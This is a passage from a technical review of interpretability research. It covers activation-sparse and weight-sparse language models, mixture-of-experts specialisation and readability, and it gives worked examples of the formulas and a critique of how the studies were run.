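Allowing fewer active neurons makes predictions worse, but a wider layer can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss, the model's average prediction error on unseen text:

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when either the width or the number of active neurons rises. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this increase, the width has to grow by a factor r such that

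r^0.038 = 8^0.015

r = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.39 ≈ 2.3

An eightfold cut in active neurons therefore requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. Using the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents gives values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. This error is about half the difference in loss that the formula predicts between K = 64 and K = 8 at this width.

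The factor of 2.3 also compares one sparse setting with another. The dense model that matches the main model's loss has 1,024 neurons per layer, so limiting active neurons to eight required layers eight times as wide. The layer calculates every neuron's sum before discarding most of them, so having few active neurons doesn't necessarily reduce computation.

Dead neurons limit how far this exchange can go, because if only eight neurons can fire on each token, some may never fire. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers checked for neurons that almost never fired and gave them new random weights. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were still dead at the end. Doubling the width to 16,384 with K = 8 raised this to 22.9%, so the 8,192 extra neurons per layer added only about 4,700 working ones. The researchers chose M = 32 for this reason. The formula doesn't show whether much wider layers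 would keep enough neurons working.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Under the superposition hypothesis, a dense layer is a compressed version of a much wider sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this idea on real text by training a dense layer to imitate the sparse middle layer of their main model. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, with no limit on how many could fire at once. It reproduced the sparse layer's outputs with a normalised error of about 8%.

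They then measured how the two sets of neurons correspond. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activations of all the dense neurons over the inputs where the sparse one was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a dense neuron represents. These numbers are consistent, since if each of 8,192 sparse neurons corresponds to 20 of 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron corresponds to 20 × 8,192 / 1,024 = 160 sparse neurons on average.

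One dense neuron illustrates this mixing. Its four largest contributors are a neuron that fires on "own" and promotes body parts, one that fires on "they" and promotes verbs, one that fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and one that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. Someone looking at the dense neuron alone would see no common theme, but its weights resemble a mix of the sparse neurons' weights. Averaging the sparse neurons' weight vectors in proportion to their contributions gave a vector whose cosine similarity to the dense neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled comparison (identical directions score 1).

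The figure of 150 may be too high. Up to eight sparse neurons fire on the same token, so the averages can link a dense neuron to all eight even if it responds to only one. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together tend to share dense neurons. That finding would be surprising, because features in the toy models could share space with little interference only because they rarely occurred together. But two sparse neurons that fire on the same inputs will have similar averages whatever the dense layer does.

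The experiment shows that compressing readable neurons produces polysemantic ones, but not that ordinary dense models, which aren't trained to imitate a sparse layer, contain a similar hidden set of readable neurons. Its main advantage over earlier tests is that the original features were learned from language rather than chosen by the experimenter. The sparse neurons can also serve as known correct answers for testing methods that extract features from dense activations, and the paper uses them to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation.

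### Small circuits in ordinary dense models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary neurons are good enough for tracing circuits. If so, training a special model may be unnecessary. The paper uses "sparse" in yet another sense, to mean that few neurons matter for a given task, even though the model's SiLU activations are almost never exactly zero.

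The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. In one type of example, the model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They measured how much the model preferred the correct verb form and used 300 pairs of sentences to pick the neurons that contributed most to this preference. They then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs, setting everything outside it to its average activation instead of zero.

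Arora and colleagues made two choices that produced much smaller circuits than in earlier work. First, they used the neurons' activations before the feed-forward layer's output weights mixed them together, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies often used the layer's outputs, after this mixing.

The second choice was to score each neuron with a method called RelP, which runs the model normally and then works backwards from the output, treating each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier. For example, SiLU is z · σ(z), and RelP holds σ(z) at its current value. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by its estimated effect on the output. If a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the preference for "are", its score is 1.5 · 0.3 = 0.45. RelP takes one backward pass, while the standard method used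 ten in these experiments and gave less accurate circuits.

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models gave supporting results.

They also traced a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the circuit's 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group didn't change the top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

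These results weaken one argument for sparse training. An investigator who already has a behaviour in mind can find a small set of responsible neurons in a normal model, without training a wider one. It is also unclear how much sparse training shrinks circuits, because Korznikov and colleagues report circuits for their sparse model but not for the dense baselines. Their median of 12 can't be compared directly with the 200 neurons in Llama, since the first figure is for a single prompt in a tiny model and the second is for a whole task in a large one.

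A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A neuron that helps with agreement could also respond to Korean text and web addresses, and a test using only agreement sentences wouldn't show this. An auditor who wants to know what a neuron does in general, or to search a model for behaviour nobody has thought to test, still needs neurons with stable meanings. The readability scores support sparse training for both purposes.

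Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Relatively few neurons matter for the task, but they are densely connected, which makes the connections even harder to interpret. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

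### From children's stories to larger models

Activation sparsity may not work as well in larger models. SoLU improved readability much less at 64 layers than at 40. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the running vector that passes from layer to layer rather than to the feed-forward neurons. In the largest model, each layer except the last two kept 64 of 2,048 entries.

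Individual entries became more specific. One came to respond to "work" in nearly every layer, and increasing it made the model write about power plants and engines. But perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose from 9.33 to 11.63, worse than the 11.22 of a dense model of the same width with only eight layers. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as competitive, which is hard to reconcile with the ARC-Easy result. They restricted a different part of the model, so a large Sparse Transformer might not lose as much, but their results are a reason not to rely on a formula fitted to five-layer models.

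Children's stories also limit which features a model can learn. Korznikov and colleagues say their neurons specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. A model of this size can't learn abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or connections across long texts. This also affects the readability scores, because a neuron that fires on loud noises is easier to describe briefly than one that represents a subtle idea. Elhage and colleagues similarly suggested that neurons in their 64-layer model may have had clear meanings that were too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

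## Mixture-of-experts models and what each expert does

The readable models described so far were small, and researchers trained them specifically to be readable. Mixture-of-experts models are already in everyday use. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten highest-ranked language models with published architectures were all of this type. Companies adopt the design to save computation. If running a few experts at a time also made neurons readable, inspectors would benefit without anyone having to train a model for that purpose.

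### How a router sends a token to its experts

As in the earlier formula, a mixture-of-experts layer outputs y = Σ g_i · E_i(x), summed over the few experts that the router scores highest for the token's vector x. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write these scores as s = R(x), a list with one number per expert. The weights g_i usually come from applying softmax to the scores, often only to those of the chosen experts, so that the weights add up to 1.

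In this example, a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. The token is represented by the vector x = (2, 1). The router holds two weights for each expert and takes their dot product with x to get that expert's score. The expert outputs in this table are invented.

| Expert | Router weights | Score | g | E(x) | g · E(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (1, 1) | (0.73, 0.73) |
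| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (4, −2) | (1.08, −0.54) |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | not computed | none |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | not computed | none |

The layer's output is the sum of the last column, (1.81, 0.19). Expert 1 has almost three times the weight of expert 2, but expert 2's contribution is larger (length 1.20, compared with 1.03) because its output before weighting is larger. For another token, x = (−1, 2), the scores are 1, −1, 5 and −2. Experts 3 and 1 run, and expert 1 gets only 2% of the weight. An inspector who knows only which experts the router chose therefore can't tell which of them mattered.

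Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together from the model's prediction errors, usually with an added penalty for uneven use. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form:

penalty = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of inputs that expert i receives, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 if all are used equally and 0.04 if one expert receives every input. The penalty depends on how many inputs each expert receives, not on what those inputs are, so an expert that handles an arbitrary mixture can keep it as low as a specialist can.

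### Superposition when features have separate experts

Chaudhari and colleagues rebuilt the toy model of superposition as a mixture of experts. Each expert compresses and reconstructs the list of features independently, and a learned router assigns each input to an expert. In one experiment, a dense model with six hidden dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a model with three experts of two dimensions each represented 8. Features held by different experts did not interfere with each other, whereas any two features in the dense model could.

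The zero overlap between features in different experts follows from the design, because only one expert runs per input and features stored in an idle expert can't affect the output. Features within the same expert still overlapped.

In a larger experiment with 100 features, the researchers divided 20 hidden dimensions in four ways: one dense block, 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1. They measured features per dimension from the squared lengths of the feature directions, so two features sharing one dimension would score 2. The dense model scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts rose. The models with experts stayed close to one feature per dimension.

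The dense model still reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature rarity, by about 0.03 to 0.08 in loss. The gap narrowed as experts were added but never closed. This qualifies the abstract, which suggests that such models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". All the models have the same number of parameters, but they also differ in computation, since the dense one uses 20 dimensions on each input and the others use four or five. The experiment therefore can't separate how much of the gap comes from less superposition and how much from less computation.

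The paper attributes these results to sparser routing, meaning that a smaller proportion of experts is active. In this experiment, though, that proportion hardly changes, at 25%, 20% and 25% for the three models with experts, while the same total capacity is divided among more and smaller experts. Another set of experiments did reduce the proportion, from one active expert out of one to one out of two or three, and the abrupt switches between ignoring and sharing a feature mostly gave way to gradual ones. But total capacity in those experiments grew with every added expert, which could by itself reduce the need for features to share capacity.

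In this paper, Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" in an unusual sense, for features that overlap little. They note that neurons can still be polysemantic in this case, as in the earlier example of two features rotated across two neurons. Even by this looser standard, 461 of 1,000 experts from 100 models with ordinary random starting weights represented no feature monosemantically.

In principle, enough experts would eliminate superposition. If at most five features are ever active at once, a model could have a separate expert for each possible set of five. For 100 features, that would take about 75 million experts.

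### Testing single neurons in real experts

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-size models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of which were examples of that concept.

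They then trained probes that could use only k neurons. For each neuron j, they computed

a_j = |average of h_j on examples − average of h_j on other tokens|

where h_j is the neuron's activation. They kept the k neurons with the largest difference, for k from 1 to 64, and trained a simple classifier on those alone. If one neuron is dedicated to a concept, the probe should do well at k = 1. If the concept is spread over many neurons, the score should climb as k grows. The score is F1, which combines how many of the tokens flagged by the probe are correct with how many of the true examples it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

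The researchers trained a probe on every layer of each dense model and on every expert in every layer of each mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best result for each concept. Probes on experts often came close to their best score using a single neuron. Probes on dense layers did worse, and the gap was widest when they used only one neuron (k = 1). This held for all four groups of concepts.

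To rule out size as the explanation, Herbst and colleagues compared two models from the same family. OLMoE-1B-7B has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, while OLMo-7B is dense and uses all 7 billion. OLMoE scored clearly higher. The share of active experts also seemed to matter. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. The researchers conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser, and suggest that future models may be transparent by design.

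### What the probes leave open

The probe on an expert uses only the tokens that the router sent there, whereas the probe on a dense layer uses all 5,000. This can change the score without any change in the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires on all 2,500 examples of a concept, and wrongly on 1,000 of the other tokens, has an F1 of 0.83. If the router sends the expert all the examples but only 100 of those 1,000 tokens, the same neuron scores 0.98.

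Filtering can also leave unequal numbers of examples and other tokens. A probe that labels every token as an example gets an F1 of 0.67 on an even mix, but 0.97 if 95% of the tokens are examples. The paper doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and say they want to measure the representation inside the expert. That is reasonable for some purposes, because a neuron in an idle expert affects nothing, so an inspector who reads it can take the router's decision into account. But then the clean signal comes from the router and the neuron together, and it doesn't show that the expert itself has less superposition.

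Choosing the best probe also biases the results, because the models have very different numbers of candidates. Each count below is the number of layers times the number of experts per layer, and the last column assumes that tokens spread evenly over experts.

| Model | Active experts | Candidate probes per concept | Tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |
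| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | about 313 |

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true score. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the best probe seems to have been chosen using the same test scores that the paper reports. If every probe had a true score of 0.80, the best of 1,024 OLMoE experts would score about 0.90, because with about 156 test tokens the chance errors are around 0.03. OLMo-7B has 1,250 test tokens and 32 candidate layers, so its best layer would score only about 0.82. This rough estimate treats F1 like an accuracy and the errors as independent. Real experts also differ in their true scores, which gives the larger pool a further advantage.

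Sparser models have more candidates and fewer tokens for each, so this bias increases in the same order as the reported trend. Mixtral and Qwen3 also differ in expert size (14,336 neurons per expert versus 768), and the researchers rounded only Mixtral's weights to 8 bits.

The appendices control for neither problem. They add more model comparisons and details of the concepts, but no probe of a dense layer restricted to the same filtered tokens, and no comparison with the same number of candidates for both kinds of model. Adding these two controls would take little work compared with what has already been done.

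The design also finds the best neuron for each concept, so it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. OLMoE's experts contain about a million neurons, and the 58 single-neuron probes can provide evidence about at most 58 of them. An auditor who picks any other neuron has no assurance that it has one meaning.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to explain each expert as a unit. They measured a token's importance to an expert by the length of g · E(x), which was 1.03 and 1.20 in the worked example. For each expert, they took the 40 short passages where it contributed most, out of about 2 million tokens of text. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of these passages and the words the expert promoted, then wrote a one-sentence label. A second run of the same model then had to distinguish ten more of the expert's passages from ten that belonged to other experts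 in the layer.

They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3, more than a thousand experts in total. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Another completes role-playing game jargon, promoting "Damage" and "AC" (armour class) where a text discusses combat rules. A Qwen3 expert handles the administrative geography of Iran.

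Such labels can be wrong. For an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations. It also fires on the first letters of words such as "jungle" and "Nissen", on file paths and on web addresses. Only 30% of the expert's own test passages matched the label.

The label and its test both use passages where the expert contributed most, so even a high score reflects only part of what the expert does. OLMoE runs one expert in eight for each token, so an average expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label is based on only 20 short passages. Tests based on the strongest examples have already made polysemantic neurons look monosemantic, and the same could happen with experts.

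The researchers also wrote 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label, and checked whether that expert responded. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert being tested should become active at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it wasn't chosen in 80% of cases.

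That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so a random expert would be idle on 87.5% of tokens. And since only eight experts run, ranking among the top eight contributors shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The useful finding is that sentences matching an expert's label consistently reached that expert, so the labels do predict routing. Herbst and colleagues estimated each expert's effect from its output and did not switch any off, so their results don't show whether the model's predictions depended on that expert.

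### Subjects, tokens or small tasks

Researchers have disagreed for years about what experts specialise in. According to Herbst and colleagues, the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek's models describe experts for broad subjects such as code or biology, while the developers of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing follows the token itself or its grammatical role. Herbst and colleagues reject both views and call experts "fine-grained task experts". The bracket-closing expert, for example, works only in LaTeX, but it performs a single operation there rather than representing mathematics as a whole.

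They support this with a score that compares the words an expert promotes with the average for its layer, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. They first sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar words, using anything from 10 to 5,000 groups. The bracket-closing expert scored 0.05 with 10 groups and 0.35 with 5,000, and in late layers generally the finest grouping scored highest. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging groups can only hide differences between two distributions, so a finer grouping will normally score higher for any expert, including one devoted to a broad subject. Comparing the tokens an expert receives with those it promotes is more informative. With 5,000 groups, the tokens that reach the bracket-closing expert are nearly typical of the layer, scoring only 0.07, compared with 0.35 for the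 tokens it promotes.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, did not choose categories in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of a mixture-of-experts layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million dictionary entries per layer, and worked out which expert was responsible for each entry. The calculation is exact because an entry's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's output plus a constant. In the worked example, an entry that uses the first number of the output receives 0.73 from expert 1 and 1.08 from expert 2, so expert 2 supplies 60% of the activation with 27% of the routing weight.

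An entry that reads the second number receives 0.73 and −0.54. The method ignores negative contributions, so it gives expert 1 all the credit. On average, this removes between one and two of the eight active experts in each case, and slightly more in the earliest layer studied.

Zhuo and colleagues define an expert as dominant for an entry if it supplies at least a fifth of the activation on average. In each of the three layers they studied, more than half the entries had exactly one dominant expert. They had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 entries for each expert in layer 30. Of the descriptions for expert 50, 86.7% concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% in a sample from the other experts. Expert 57 specialised in web pages, expert 1 in geometry, and expert 76 in arithmetic and polynomials.

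So this model has subject specialists, but their subjects are narrower than "code" or "mathematics". When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into groups, it put 28 in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning. It put another 36 in groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, language, or names and identifiers. These results cover one layer of one model, and a language model supplied both the descriptions and the groups.

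The dispute may persist partly because experts are the wrong size of unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual neurons in six models. A neuron's score combines its activation, its expert's routing weight and the size of its output weights:

I = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

Here p is the routing weight, a is the activation, w is the neuron's column of output weights, and the sum runs over all tokens in a body of text. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and some were multiple-choice questions. For each kind of text, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

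Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. Format mattered as well as subject, since questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35%. The neurons for one kind of text were spread across many experts, most of which were also used for other kinds. A count of which experts are chosen can therefore look disorganised even if the neurons in those experts are well organised.

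Zhou and colleagues tested the claim that routing merely follows tokens by repeating the comparison with only the tokens that occur in every kind of text. Shared tokens explained part of the overlap between subjects, but most of the difference within and between subjects remained, so the model uses different neurons for the same word in a medical text and in a program. The strength of the pattern varies by model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts containing the most neurons for a subject received a share of that subject's tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share of other text. In the older Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was under 4 points.

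Ye and colleagues argue for a larger unit of analysis, the path that a token takes through several layers. They split each token's vector into the part that affects routing and the part that doesn't. In the middle layers of six models, a token's language, identity and position lay mostly in the part that doesn't affect routing, which fits poorly with a purely token-based account. The first and last layers fit that account better, because the part that affects routing did contain this information there.

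Ye and colleagues grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b by their path, meaning the top-scoring expert at each of nine middle layers. One group contained the word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In Qwen3, a colon takes visibly different paths when it marks a data type in Python, introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes. Ye and colleagues call paths monosemantic (having one meaning) and single experts polysemantic (having several), though they rely mostly on earlier studies for the claim about experts.

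With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, and the study sorted about 10 million tokens. Tokens on the same path must match at all nine layers, so they are likely to have much in common. An inspector couldn't check even a small fraction of the paths one by one. The method also follows only the top expert at each layer, while gpt-oss-20b runs four.

The studies together indicate that experts divide the work, but not according to a single principle. Some experts handle narrow subjects, some handle small formatting tasks, and some handle several unrelated tasks. Expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3 covers both algorithms and physical fitness, and one of its entries fires only on the "less than or equal" sign in a binary search. An auditor who labelled this expert after seeing it process only a program would miss the physical fitness half of its function.

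### Mixed neurons inside experts

A coherent expert can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues report that the average expert in layer 30 of Qwen3 dominates about 9,170 dictionary entries. Each expert has only 768 neurons to produce them, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Dictionaries of this size often split one feature into several entries, so the ratio may overstate the number of features per neuron, but it still makes one meaning per neuron unlikely.

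Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence of sharing. Of the neurons most important for one kind of text, on average only 28% to 40% were among the most important for that kind alone. Some of this overlap is harmless, because a neuron that handles commas is useful in every kind of text, and because the study counts questions and free text on the same subject as different kinds. A neuron can have several uses without having several meanings, but an inspector can't assume that a neuron in the "medicine" set is about medicine.

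The usual design of an expert does nothing to prevent this. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, counted active neurons in a small model that ran two experts of 2,048 neurons each. With GELU, a smooth activation function similar to SiLU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons had nonzero activations, even though the router had left three quarters of the layer unused. Herbst and colleagues likewise say that some superposition probably remains within experts and perhaps between them.

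### An expert layer built for readability

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make activation sparse inside each expert as well. A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most blocks of neurons output zero. In their earlier tests, width and sparsity both seemed to make models easier to interpret, so they made two changes to the standard design.

The first is to use ReLU in the experts, which cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. The other change is a router that picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the average μ and spread σ of the sums that an expert's neurons would produce:

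expected active neurons = D · Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. An expert with 2,048 neurons and μ/σ = 0 should have half active, or 1,024. At μ/σ = −1, the estimate is about 325, and the router would rank that expert higher.

The researchers first trained models with equal numbers of active parameters on records of 16 million chess games, where the position on the board supplies known correct answers. The coverage score measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, and the reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

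| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Same, with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts improve on the dense model here, but they have four times as many neurons in total, so the extra width may account for some of the gain. MoE-X raises the reconstruction score further, almost entirely through ReLU, but barely changes coverage. The special router adds about 0.01 to each score.

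*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, with 262,144 tiny experts in each layer. The model's size stays manageable because the parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. In the chess test, both versions of Monet scored lower than the plain dense model, although the toy-model results imply that so many experts should leave little superposition. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's experts are combinations of shared parts and so can't work independently. They were testing a rival design on a task its developers hadn't chosen, but their results are a reason not to trust claims of readability made without a common test.

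In language tasks, lost capability shows up as higher perplexity. The fair comparison is with Switch, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

| Test text | Switch, small | MoE-X, small | Switch, medium | MoE-X, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 18.36 | 19.42 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
| LAMBADA | 27.63 | 28.11 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

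The small MoE-X does worse on three of the four texts, by 2% to 9%, and better on one. The medium version does better on two and worse on two, with no difference above about 4%. The loss in performance is therefore modest and may shrink with size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the paper's main comparison, MoE-X beats GPT-2 on every text, but this comparison favours MoE-X because its small version uses 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 uses 124 million.

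In an automatic labelling test on 1,000 neurons, the small MoE-X was about as readable as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium one was more readable. MoE-X also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, because its neurons are part of the model itself. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity on OpenWebText from 22.83 to 31.60. The largest MoE-X uses 555 million parameters per token, about a fifth of what Qwen3-30B-A3B uses, and nobody has yet reported whether the design stays competitive at the scale of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

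## Language models with most connections set to zero

Even in MoE-X, where few neurons fire, each neuron keeps a full set of connections. Gao and colleagues limited the connections themselves. If a neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections needed elsewhere in the model. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

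### Training under a limit on connections

The models are small transformers, most with eight layers, that predict Python code. Training starts from an ordinary dense network. After each update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training to its target, about one weight in a thousand for the sparsest models.

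A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again during training. Suppose a grid may keep two of its four weights, which are currently (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0), and an update changes them to (0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The two largest are now 0.8 and 0.3, so the grid becomes (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0). Training can move a connection to a more useful place like this only because it calculates a change for every weight, including the zeros. Training a sparse model therefore takes as much computation per step as training a dense one of the same size.

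Besides keeping only one activation in four, Gao and colleagues give each neuron at least four connections, which reduces the number of dead neurons. They also add one dense part, a table that scores every possible next token using only the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to read, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

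### Cutting a model down to one task

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. In their terms, a circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the running vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a learned number τ_i, which decides whether it stays:

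activation used = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · x̄_i, where m_i = 1 if τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise

Here x_i is the node's normal activation and x̄_i is its average over the training data. A deleted node therefore outputs a constant, so it can no longer carry information about the input. Learning adjusts the τ values to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Training normally follows slopes, but a switch between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The method therefore uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve as a substitute when it calculates updates. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

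At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Counting edges favours sparse models, because the same number of nodes will have fewer connections between them. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

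With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller and easier to read but made predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model has more places to put each connection. Choosing one position out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, and choosing one out of a million takes about 20, so the same number of weights can encode more information. Each neuron in a wider model also has fewer connections. Longer training improved predictions too, but it generally made circuits larger.

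### How the model closes a quotation mark

The simplest circuit described in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It handles strings that open with a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark. First, two neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One has a positive activation for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

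An attention head then copies the type to the point where the string should close. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which in this circuit are single numbers. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values. Here the detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value, while the query is nearly constant.

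Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the other nine tokens so far. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have the value 0, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. The model predicts a double mark if the output is positive and a single one if it is negative.

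The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could probably have found a circuit this isolated without starting from a task. Across the whole training set, though, some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things.

The researchers traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The circuit for variable types is less tidy. When the code defines a variable called "current", one attention head copies the name onto the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again, another head attends to the token carrying that name and retrieves the type. The channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could understand this circuit without knowing the task.

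### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

The third circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket, as in the flat list [1, 2, 3], or two, as in the nested list [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. An attention head gives each opening bracket a positive value and attends equally to all tokens, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A second head signals a double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

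An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. This table uses an invented threshold of 0.15.

| Input | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

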